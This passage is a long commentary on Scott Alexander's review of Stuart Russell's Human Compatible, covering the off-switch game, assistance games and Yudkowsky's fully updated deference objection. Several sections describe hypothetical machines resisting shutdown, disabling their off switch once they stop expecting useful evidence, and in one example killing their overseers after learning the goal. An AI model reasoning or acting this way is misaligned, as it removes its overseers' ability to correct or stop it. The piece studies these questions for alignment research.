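# Scott Alexander's review of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

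## The book, the reviewer and the case for worrying about superintelligence

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is about the dangers of highly capable artificial intelligence and a way of building machines that might avoid them. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed it in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), published on 30 January. He admired the book and recommended it widely, but was nervous about how Russell wins readers over.

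Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use. The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded, but drew no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and in 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on it.

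Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name. Many readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, came from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose members discussed AI risk long before most academics did. More than half of the 8,043 people who answered the blog's 2020 survey worked in programming, engineering, mathematics or physics. Alexander also had a small personal interest in the book because Russell cites him in it with approval. He jokes that the index has no entry for "singleton" (a single power that controls the world) but does have one for Slate Star Codex.

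Viking published the book on 8 October 2019, and a 2023 reissue added an afterword on later developments. The first three chapters cover intelligence in people and machines, the next three discuss the problems of giving machines intelligence, and the last four present Russell's proposal. Russell writes in the preface that the book is for a general audience, but he hopes it will also convince AI specialists to rethink their fundamental assumptions.

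### The worry

Superintelligence here means AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all tasks that matter. Russell begins with what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, humans became smarter, and the survival of gorillas now depends on humans. He admits that this alone is just a queasy feeling, and the only remedy that follows from it is to stop building such machines.

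Russell's main argument is about goals. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a designer gives a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. But people can't write down everything they care about, and a machine that optimises hard will often push whatever they left out to an extreme. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible would drive at 180 miles an hour. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly might give everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Russell names this problem after King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A weak machine with a bad objective does limited damage, and its owners can correct it. A stronger one does more harm and also has a reason to resist correction, since it will fail at its task if somebody turns it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."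 The argument doesn't assume that the machine hates anyone or has an instinct for survival.

### The book as an artifact

The Slate Star Codex review has five parts. Alexander opens with the book's importance and a comparison with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), then discusses Russell's chapter on the AI debate. In part three he explains Russell's proposal to build machines that are unsure what people want and must learn it. Part four covers the chapter on present-day misuses of AI, a chapter that makes him uneasy. In the last part he concludes that the book will teach the general public what AI safety is and show his own readers what it sounds like from somebody other than him.

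Alexander calls the book important "as an artifact", meaning as proof that a top scientist thinks AI safety deserves a book. Bostrom's book had already played that role, but Bostrom is a philosopher and his book was five years old. Alexander knows this is an argument about authority, and he introduces it half-jokingly with Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. He also overstates Russell's credentials a little, since the neurosurgery professorship he lists was an adjunct post that ended in 2011. But authority was part of the dispute, because some sceptics held that only outsiders worried about superintelligence. A book by the co-author of the standard AI textbook is a fair answer to that claim.

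Alexander's comparison of Russell with Bostrom is mostly about tone. Bostrom asked what would happen if an AI froze all of humanity or turned the whole Earth into computing hardware, and his only excuse was that it might come true. Alexander can imagine his mother reading Russell and nodding along. He thinks this is because Russell starts with familiar news, such as Facebook and self-driving cars, uses it to establish that machines with the wrong goals cause trouble, and goes into the far future only when he must. Russell's usual example of an advanced machine is Robbie, a household robot who shops and books appointments for a woman called Harriet. The book still includes all the strange parts, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction of "unhuman superminds" teeming in cyberspace, but they don't sound strange. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* similarly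 called the approach more "practical and down-to-earth" than that of earlier books. Alexander first credits Russell's talent for making the subject sound normal, then wonders whether Russell is simply describing how a sober researcher came to it.

### Russell's replies to the sceptics

Alexander's favourite chapter is the sixth, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", in which Russell writes that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would pose a serious risk. Some objections he collects are easy to refute, such as an unnamed AI researcher's argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Alexander admires Russell's method of applying a sceptic's reasoning to a familiar case to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion. The method works better on some objections than on others.

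Russell has a good reply to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had written that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still control what happens to them. A machine needs an advantage only in the abilities that decide who controls whom, so the lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't protect people. Whether machines will ever gain those abilities is a separate question, which Kelly's argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in his post *Human Compatible* (Bayesian Investor, 2020), thought Russell had contradicted himself, having earlier dismissed talk of rising "machine IQ" as nonsense. That seems wrong, because Russell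 repeats in the reply to Kelly that a single score misdescribes machines, and argues that the danger remains without one.

Russell's reply to AI100, a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, is weaker. The study's first report stated that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible." Russell compares this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and he reasonably asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. But he describes the report as holding that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, which drops the "probably" and extends a claim about a race of robots to AI in general. Alexander quotes the passage without pointing this out. Russell's historical example is stronger. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and within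 a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One case cannot show that AI will go the same way, but it does show that experts can be badly wrong when they rule something out.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, had said that fearing superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell compares it instead to a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. People would not wait until 2068 to prepare, because nobody could say beforehand how long a defence would take to build. Superintelligence has not arrived, but it is no longer remote enough for Ng's comparison to work. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

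Three quick fixes remain, and Alexander's summary of each in Slate Star Codex differs from what Russell wrote. One is to switch the machine off. Alexander answers that a truly malicious AI would hide its malice. In Russell's account, the machine stops people from switching it off because it is pursuing the objective its makers gave it, and it needs no malice to do so. His version is more worrying, since well-meaning builders could produce such a machine by accident. But his argument depends on the machine having a fixed objective, an assumption his own proposal sets out to remove. He also moves quickly from the machine having a reason to resist to its succeeding, and supports that step only with the word "superintelligent".

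A boxed machine can answer questions but not act on the world. In his summary, Alexander says flatly that boxing would not work, because a clever enough machine would find a way out. Russell is more hopeful and thinks some of the difficulties may be solvable, though he considers them real. The machine would have an incentive to seize more computing power or to steer its questioners towards easy questions, and nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans. At a 2018 workshop he went further, saying that if he knew superintelligence would arrive within a decade, he would try to persuade developers to build only a question-answering system and hold off on anything that chooses its own actions.

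Alexander then gives an answer he considers better. Russell imagines thousands of AIs in use by nearly everyone for nearly everything, and keeping them all in boxes is no more plausible than keeping electricity in a box. His argument is stronger because it holds even if somebody builds a perfect box. It also counts against Russell's fallback plan, which relies on developers settling for the trillions of dollars that a boxed system would still be worth.

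Alexander's summary of merging with the machines is "Sounds hard." Russell doubts that it is too hard, because brains adapt to cochlear implants and robot arms without anyone fully understanding how, and they might adapt to computers too. He objects that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. That is a judgement about which future to want, and somebody like Elon Musk, who sees merging as a defence, could accept it and still want the surgery as a precaution.

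### How weak is the claim?

Alexander asks whether he and Russell are being too harsh on the sceptics, and decides that they are not. He argues in Slate Star Codex that Russell defends a much weaker proposition than Bostrom's, with no sudden takeoff or swarms of nanobots. In his account, Russell claims only that if technology keeps advancing, AI will eventually become smarter than people, and that maybe people should worry about this. The description is fair as far as the premises go. Russell does discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but he treats it as a possibility, and his argument does not depend on it.

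David Leslie in *Nature* and Melanie Mitchell in the *New York Times* doubted that superintelligence would come. They also thought a truly intelligent machine would have too much common sense to suffocate humanity while fixing the oceans, as one of Russell's imagined machines does. Russell had already replied to this kind of argument in his chapter, where he says that a machine can understand that people object and still have no reason to care.

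The economist Robin Hanson is harder to answer, because his case does not depend on superintelligence being impossible. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, posted on Overcoming Bias later in 2020, he objects to how much Russell is asking for. Hanson says Russell sounds as though he wants a few people to look into a problem, but is in fact asking AI and related fields to abandon all fixed objectives, even a GPS's goal of minimising travel time, and build systems that infer everything people want from everything they do. Hanson thinks Russell has come nowhere near justifying so large a change so early. He argues that engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its failures, and that future AI might consist of many narrow services, as the engineer Eric Drexler has suggested, none of them with much scope for catastrophe. He rejects the asteroid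 comparison because astronomers know what an asteroid is. He instead compares Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when the sensible course was to gather general resources and wait.

The first half of this argument is right. Russell himself writes of steering AI in "a radically new direction", and Alexander defends the modest premise but not the demanding conclusion. The second half was a reasonable bet in 2020 but is much weaker now. Hanson quotes Russell's timeline of about eighty years, which Russell called more conservative than that of a typical AI researcher, and on that schedule waiting would have done little harm. Engineers now have highly capable systems to study, so Hanson's own rule no longer supports waiting.

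McCluskey falls somewhere between the two. In a post on Bayesian Investor two weeks before Alexander's review, he was fairly convinced that machines built to Russell's principles would be relatively safe, but less sure that anyone could build them in time to compete with riskier designs. Researchers knew how to train a system on examples or a measurable reward, but not how to give it an objective that depends on ideas like "human" or "preference" before it had learned what those words mean. He also feared that a system might mistake its first guess about people's wishes for the real objective and then resist correction, which would recreate the Midas problem. He gave Russell's rules something like a 5% or 10% chance of proving a good solution, but still thought them worth a fair amount of research.

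### The closing quotation, and what Russell signed later

Chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* ends with a joke that Alexander wrote in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Sceptics think a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems, but nobody should panic or try to ban AI research; believers insist that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems. Alexander quotes this in his review and adds that he couldn't have put it better himself. He meant what the joke says about bans, and in a passage that Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* reproduces, he agrees "whole-heartedly" with the sceptics that demanding them is foolish.

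In 2019 Russell held much the same view. He wrote that he recoiled at the prospect of a ban and doubted that one could work, because progress happens on whiteboards around the world and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid.

He has since signed two documents that call for much more than a couple of bright people. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had just released. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

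Russell plays down the second document. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text is closer to the second description, since it contains the word "prohibition" and sets conditions that nobody has yet met. On either reading, the joke in Russell's book no longer describes the believers, partly because of Russell himself.

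His position has changed less than it appears. In 2018 he had already said what he would do if superintelligence were a decade away, and The Decoder reports that the 2025 statement describes companies racing to build it within "the coming decade". But the statement would also prohibit building a superintelligent machine in a box, which he was willing to do in 2018.

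## Machines that are unsure what people want, and whether they would let themselves be switched off

Russell's answer to the Midas problem is to stop giving machines objectives they treat as final. Under his three proposed principles, a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out unsure what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from what people do.

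Alexander explains the idea in Slate Star Codex with a machine that he orders to make paperclips. The machine's goal is to do what Alexander wants, which it can only estimate, using the order as evidence. If the machine thinks he probably wants a particular metal rod made into paperclips but might want the entire world made into them, it asks before it starts, because a wrong guess would take it further from its goal.

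Suppose a machine starts turning its owner's dog into paperclips, and he shouts and lunges for the off switch. A machine with a fixed goal would treat the lunge as an obstacle, but Russell's machine, which is unsure what its owner wants, would treat it as evidence that something it is doing is unwelcome. It would therefore stay still, "happy to be turned off". The same reasoning applies to praise. A machine whose reward is hearing "thank you" might, once it is strong enough, hold its owner at gunpoint and make him say the words a million times. A machine that treats thanks only as a sign that it has pleased him would gain nothing by forcing him to say them.

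Alexander found all this encouraging, but he admits he skipped "a lot of controversial math". That math shows when the machine would let itself be switched off.

### The assistance game

Russell's proposal grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner starts with a goal and learns which actions achieve it, while an inverse learner observes someone's actions and infers their goal. Engineers have used the method to make a helicopter perform aerobatics by learning from a skilled pilot. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, some people in AI safety imagined using it to infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise them.

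One weakness of that plan is that it treats people as if they were acting alone. Somebody who knows that a robot is watching can teach it, for instance by doing a task in a more revealing way than usual. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's centre, discusses this in his Alignment Newsletter on the book. The robot also has to keep track of whose goal it is. If it watches a man drink coffee, it should aim to get coffee for him, not for itself.

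In 2016 Russell's group published a model that deals with both points, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called the assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and share one reward, R(s, h, m; θ), where s is the state of the world, h and m are their respective actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the machine starts with a prior over its possible values and revises it as it watches the human. Both try to maximise the expected sum of R over the whole game, usually with later rewards counting for less. Because the machine's reward depends on θ itself and not on what anyone says about it, the machine has a reason to learn θ and gains nothing from faked approval.

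### The off-switch game

A smaller model covers the case of the dog. The philosopher Sven Neth describes and then criticizes it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). A machine is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act, which yields U, or do nothing, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to decide. If the human approves, the machine acts, which yields U. If the human refuses, which amounts to switching the machine off, the result is 0.

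Russell's example is Rob, a digital assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from -40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice rejects the other 40% of bookings, which would have been worth -20 to her on average.

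Russell's group published the general result as a theorem in 2017. If U is the action's value to the human, and the human approves exactly when U is zero or more, deferring to the human is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the machine's uncertainty. The best the machine can do without asking is max(E[U], 0), which is never larger. If the machine gives any probability to the action being good and any to its being bad, leaving the switch in human hands is strictly better, even if the machine is 99% sure of its plan.

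The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, listed among its findings that machines solving an assistance game "allow themselves to be switched off" (CHAI, 2022). The theorem proves this only when the human always decides rightly and the machine is certain of that. Alexander omits this condition from his account of the dog.

### When the human's answer may be wrong

Neth changes the example so that the hotel is worth between -10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only half a point.

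Alice's answer may also be misleading, with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying, perhaps to herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 - 41ε. Almost all of the loss comes from good bookings that she turns down by mistake. Once ε passes about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. For the first hotel, asking is worth 18 - 26ε, so Rob would keep asking until Alice's answers misled him about 31% of the time. Whether the machine defers depends on how confident it is in its plan and how much it trusts her judgement.

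Neth points out that any error rate above zero has the same effect if Rob is confident enough, so the argument doesn't depend on a rate above 1%, which may sound pessimistic for a question about a hotel. Building a machine that assumes people never mislead it wouldn't help much, because it would be bad at any task that involves dealing with people.

Rob would still be glad to hear Alice's answer, since he gives up nothing to get it, but he might not act on it. With ε at 2%, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth also doubts that machines will always want information, because the proof that free information never hurts assumes a reasoner who is certain to update its beliefs perfectly, and perfect updating is too hard to compute in general. So machines aren't guaranteed to listen, but this doesn't show that real ones would often refuse to.

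Alexander's "happy to be turned off" therefore applies to a machine that has real doubts about its plan and trusts its owner. The machine in his example has already started on the dog without asking, so it was probably confident that its owner would approve, and it might take his shout for a mistake. It would probably still stop, because people who rush to switch off a machine to save their dog are very rarely mistaken about what they want, but that falls short of Russell's goal of "provably beneficial" machines.

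Neth accepts that a machine with a sensible prior should sometimes overrule people, as when a toddler tells it to drive into a lake. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make the machine safe even if its builders had specified its goals badly. If the builders now have to get the prior right, they have much the same problem as before.

### The problem of the prior

Alexander did raise this difficulty, using the example of a robot with excellent evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, when in fact she values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that prices might depend on the day, it can never learn that they do. Updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. A robot that believed in a single price might settle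 on the weekly average of about 31 cents, which is wrong every day, and become more confident in it as it gathered more data.

Letting the robot consider every possible rule is no better. The evidence would fit the rule that she values paperclips at 80 cents, but it would fit equally well the rule that she values them at 80 cents at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January while standing in her bedroom. The robot would have no basis for predicting how she values them at 12:09. To generalise, it has to favour some rules over others before it sees any evidence, and somebody has to choose which.

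Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of a machine that handles this, but says that current thinking in machine learning covers the general idea. Alexander calls that "half-meaningless and half-reassuring". Shah reports that the book also suggests the machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones predict badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but it might take far too much computing power, and it isn't clear how it would handle people whose preferences change.

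### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a deeper objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The 2020 review only linked to this objection. Alexander returned to it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and said he had struggled for a long time to understand it.

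In his version, a machine thinks humans are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, so blue is probably wrong. The machine could keep making blue paperclips, change to red paperclips, change to staples, make half of each, or let the programmer switch it off.

There is a good case for the machine letting itself be switched off. If it splits its effort between the two possible goals, it achieves half of the possible value. The humans know which goal they want and will pursue it once the machine is off. If they would achieve more than half of what the machine could, it should let them switch it off. With thousands of possible goals instead of two, a compromise would serve each goal much worse, and even clumsy humans would do better.

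But the machine has a sixth option, which is to refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has nothing left to learn, and then pursue whatever goal it has arrived at. By its own standards, this beats the other five. Alexander imagines a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, because only they know which colour that is. The machine asks them, learns that the colour is red, then kills them all and makes red paperclips.

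Leaving the machine permanently unsure wouldn't help. If no evidence can settle its remaining doubts, it averages over the goals it still considers possible and pursues the average as though it were a fixed goal. It can also predict this, which gives it a reason to protect itself now. Arbital considers making the machine believe that it can't learn the true goal by watching people, but that would remove its reason to defer to them. Deferring makes sense only if people's behaviour follows the true goal, and in that case the machine can learn the goal from their behaviour.

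### What Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about

Alexander sent his post to both men and published their replies in Astral Codex Ten. The post argued that Russell only replaces the problem of writing human preferences into a machine with the problem of writing rules for inferring them, and that people's preferences are hard to infer. Alexander had spent that day writing and deleting paragraphs while frowning at his keyboard, and he wondered whether a machine would conclude that this was what he wanted out of life.

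Russell answered that by this standard computer science has never made any progress. He argued that writing down a correct method for finding square roots is a real advance on guessing the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a good enough rule for learning preferences might produce a machine that nobody would ever want to stop, but that people wouldn't be able to stop it if the rule turned out to be wrong.

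Russell also thought the machine would let people switch it off. It would begin with a weak prior and converge slowly, asking permission and acting cautiously. He saw no problem with the machine continuing to observe if that was certain to be harmless, and if that wasn't certain, the machine would have a reason to ask. Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, let alone right.

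Russell argues that the paperclip story proves very little, because it depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything except humans wanting a universe of paperclips in one of three colours. He adds that a machine whose goal was 0.1% off would still give people 99.9% of the possible value, far more than they would achieve alone. But he measures the error by how much value is lost. Yudkowsky fears that a small mistake in the rule could lead to a goal that would lose all of it, and Russell's figure doesn't rule that out.

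Alexander declined to pick a winner, but he identified the crux. Yudkowsky is right if the machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what humans want, and otherwise Russell is. This seems correct, and it is awkward for Russell. An off switch is most useful when everything else has failed, including the machine's model of its owners, but his argument for the switch stops working in that case. Shah's newsletter reports that the researcher Ryan Carey had already made this point about assistance games.

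Shah himself was less worried. He thought a machine that had learned all it could should at least know that people don't like being killed. He granted that it might disable its switch, but thought it might then do nothing until it had worked out how to be useful, which he didn't consider a catastrophe. He thought the objection was serious only if nobody could write down even a reasonable prior, which he called "quite a strong claim".

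In comments on the forum LessWrong in June 2022, Shah himself called assistance games a great framework but said he didn't work on them because he expected advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning. In deep learning, training searches for a program that scores well on examples, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. For Russell's scheme to work, that program would have to be unsure about human preferences and learn about them from people. But engineers can check only how it behaves on the examples, and many programs that reason differently would behave the same way on them.

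Russell doesn't really dispute this. He told Alexander that researchers know how to make machines play assistance games, just not machines based purely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. The leading AI companies have not taken that approach so far. That makes Shah's objection more pressing now than Yudkowsky's, which concerns the final beliefs of an assistance-game superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to build.

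### Attempts to build one

The most ambitious attempt so far is a hybrid of the kind Russell had in mind. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the human can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

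A standard learning algorithm failed because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the human's next move, then searches through possible plans, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. Working with a simulated human, it built about 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating such a helper. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

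This is a small, working version of Alexander's dog example. But the researchers had the blueprints, so during training they could tell the assistant exactly what the human had wanted. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection, so it had a suitable prior. Nobody has such a collection for human values. The game also has no off switch, so we can't learn from it whether a more capable assistant would leave one alone. In future work, Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply the method to language models, with a second model judging whether the assistant has done what the user wanted.

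A robot can fail to help a person even when the right goal is among those it considers possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. They have stacked two and have two left. One possible shape needs both at the side, and the other, mixed shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side and puts a block there. The robot calculates that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have made the same move half the time, so the move only doubles the odds of the correct shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability below one third, it still rates the mixed shape as likelier and puts its block on top. The person could not have got the shape they wanted by starting on top either, because the robot would then have put its block at the side.

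The solution, published in July 2026, is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean they want the other shape. The robot then gets the answer right from any prior above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible teamwork, provided every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

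The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and the demonstration has only two goals and a simulated human. The robot is corrigible in the sense that a person can steer it to any goal it has considered. Yudkowsky worries about a machine that has never considered the right goal, and no signal could steer such a machine to that goal.

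## Whether present-day harms are a sound way to argue for future danger

Alexander agreed with Russell that superintelligence is worth worrying about, but he was nervous about the chapter on the misuses of AI, which he suspected of being "an irrelevant middle chapter". In it, Russell asks readers to treat what follows as a call to act, then covers surveillance, drones, deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), algorithmic bias, job losses and social media algorithms. Alexander found some of these worrying, but he thought the press had exaggerated deepfakes, bias and online radicalisation, and he saw little evidence that automation was destroying jobs.

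### From deepfakes to superintelligence

Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex that only careful readers will see that Russell appreciates most of the objections, though he doesn't accuse Russell of getting the facts wrong. He parodies the chapter as announcing in capital letters that AI could be killing you and your family, conceding in lower case that studies show this is probably not happening, and adding in capitals that your leaders are powerless to stop it.

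Russell knew from experience how little a caveat can do. Physics Today retells a story from the book in which someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked him when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed that it would be within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

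Alexander thinks the chapter helps Russell make AI risk sound normal. The media have already frightened people about AI, so Russell only has to mention deepfakes for readers to realise they already believe AI is dangerous. He can then add that future AI will be the same "but even more".

Russell's main argument is about the Midas problem, in which machines do harm because their makers gave them the wrong objective. Deepfakes, surveillance and killer drones would be poor evidence for this problem even if every alarming headline about them were true, because those machines do what their users want. Alexander doesn't mention this weakness. Social media is a better example, although it is one of the cases he doubts. If an algorithm radicalised people because its makers had told it to maximise clicks, that would be a small, real case of a machine achieving its objective at the expense of what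 people care about.

Russell's argument for future danger doesn't depend on the misuse chapter, which he may have meant only as a warning about misuse. Alexander objects to the chapter's effect on readers who won't distinguish misuse from that future danger.

### Crying wolf

Alexander warns that a movement known for falling for every panic about AI could "cry wolf one too many times" and lose its credibility just when it needed it. He draws a comparison with climate science. Some people on the American right say that climatologists used to worry about global cooling, so nobody should believe them about global warming. Alexander thinks they are wrong, because global cooling "was never really a big thing". But he imagines the same people saying in 2040 that AI scientists used to worry about deepfakes, so nobody should believe them about the Singularity (the point at which machines far outstrip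 people), and he thinks they might be right this time.

Alexander answers himself: "Haha, as if our society actually punished people for being wrong". He asks whether anyone lost status for saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, that Donald Trump had definitely colluded with Russia, or that global warming wasn't real. He concludes that Russell's approach is probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", but he still feels a visceral "ick" at associating with something that might not be accurate.

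This answer seems too quick, because a person can keep their status after a false alarm and still find that fewer people believe the next one. His own example also counts against him. If critics still bring up global cooling decades later, some people remember failed warnings, or at least find them useful. But those critics are blaming climatologists for a panic that hardly happened, so even scrupulously careful AI researchers might be blamed too.

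Alexander admits that the worry sounds ridiculous, because people who think superintelligent robots will destroy humanity would be distancing themselves from people who think fake videos might fool someone on YouTube, on the grounds that the second group goes beyond the evidence. He defends it with an example about the weather. The forecast high in San Francisco for the next day was 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and he thinks it more likely that runaway global warming will boil the world in a hundred years than that the city will reach 75 degrees that day. Extreme claims about the far future can be easier to defend than modest claims about the present that the evidence has ruled out.

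That is true, but the standard is easy to meet. Claims about the far future often go unrefuted because nobody can test them yet, so a movement that made only such claims could avoid being proved wrong without being trustworthy. The comparison gives Russell a good reason to drop any false claims about the present, but it gives readers no extra reason to believe his claims about the future.

Alexander sees the same tension in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It attracts people with "hooks", such as the claim that $3,000 can save a life or the question of whether you would rescue a drowning child, but its leading thinkers spend much of their time on other things, including existential risks, persuading people to change careers and promoting plant-based meat. Alexander has no strong opinion about what the movement should do. He thinks Russell has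 shown that a book can be extremely persuasive about a difficult idea and still make fewer errors per page than the New York Times would. He sees no obvious disadvantage to this, but it still makes him nervous.

### Telling people what convinced you

In the first comment on the Slate Star Codex review, Zack M. Davis urged Alexander to listen to the "ick". Davis pointed out that Alexander was treating honesty as a way to stay trusted, and that another reason to be honest is that other people need accurate information. If you report the evidence and arguments that actually convinced you, your audience can combine them with what they already know and decide for themselves.

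This objection is better than Alexander's own because it holds even if nobody is caught. He replies that society rarely punishes people for being wrong, but that doesn't help a reader who now believes something false.

Davis applied the same standard to the $3,000 figure. If it was wrong, people were spending a lot of money on the basis of false information. Several commenters thought his reason for doubting it was confused, since the figure is the cost of saving the next life, not an average for all of them. Another commenter, notpeerreviewed, made a more useful point. If the true cost were $10,000, the mistake would hurt effective altruists' credibility a bit, but they would still look like fairly normal people who had got something wrong, whereas asking for money to stop a godlike AI looks weird. Leading with present-day harms makes a movement look less weird but gives critics more chances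 to prove it wrong.

Alexander suspected that Russell is "just recounting his own intellectual journey". If so, Russell may already meet Davis's standard. One reader who had talked with Russell thought Alexander's suspicion was mostly right, and found the book closer than the traditional futurist story to their own reasons for worrying about AI.

That is a good defence of the book's main argument. Russell spent his career in a field that builds machines to optimise objectives, and this plausibly led him to worry about wrong objectives. The defence doesn't cover deepfakes, which can't have convinced him because he was already worried by 2013, and they had been available for only "a couple of years" when Alexander wrote in 2020.

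### The complaint from the other side

Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, who reviewed the book for Physics Today, thought Russell's treatment of current AI ethics "commendable" but wanted more about the benefits of AI, such as better weather forecasts. Dihal's main objection was that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice. Dihal argued that existing AI already threatened people's safety and privacy, and that its servers' heavy electricity use threatened the climate. Dihal wished Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when people are creating enough problems with the AI they have. Dihal accepted that some brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but only "a few".

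Alexander worried that citing present-day harms would discredit warnings about future danger, while Dihal worried that such warnings would distract from the harms. Dihal's view is hardest to dismiss where the two compete for the same money and researchers, because a theorem about off switches does not help people whom a biased algorithm is harming now. But Dihal also argued, without giving evidence, that superintelligence within our children's lifetime was a much smaller risk than their facing catastrophic warming or a world war. That comparison was easier to believe in early 2020, when superintelligence seemed much further off.

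A book that uses one danger to introduce another could also help efforts to address both. This depends on how readers respond, and most of the available evidence comes from AI researchers.

### What AI researchers make of Russell's argument

Russell hoped to change specialists' minds as well as the public's. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, by a former summer researcher at his centre, quotes a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, saying the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns. But the quotation comes from an endorsement, and publishers choose endorsements that praise the book.

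Surveys by the research group AI Impacts are more informative. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group presented one of Russell's arguments, in the same words each time, to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences.

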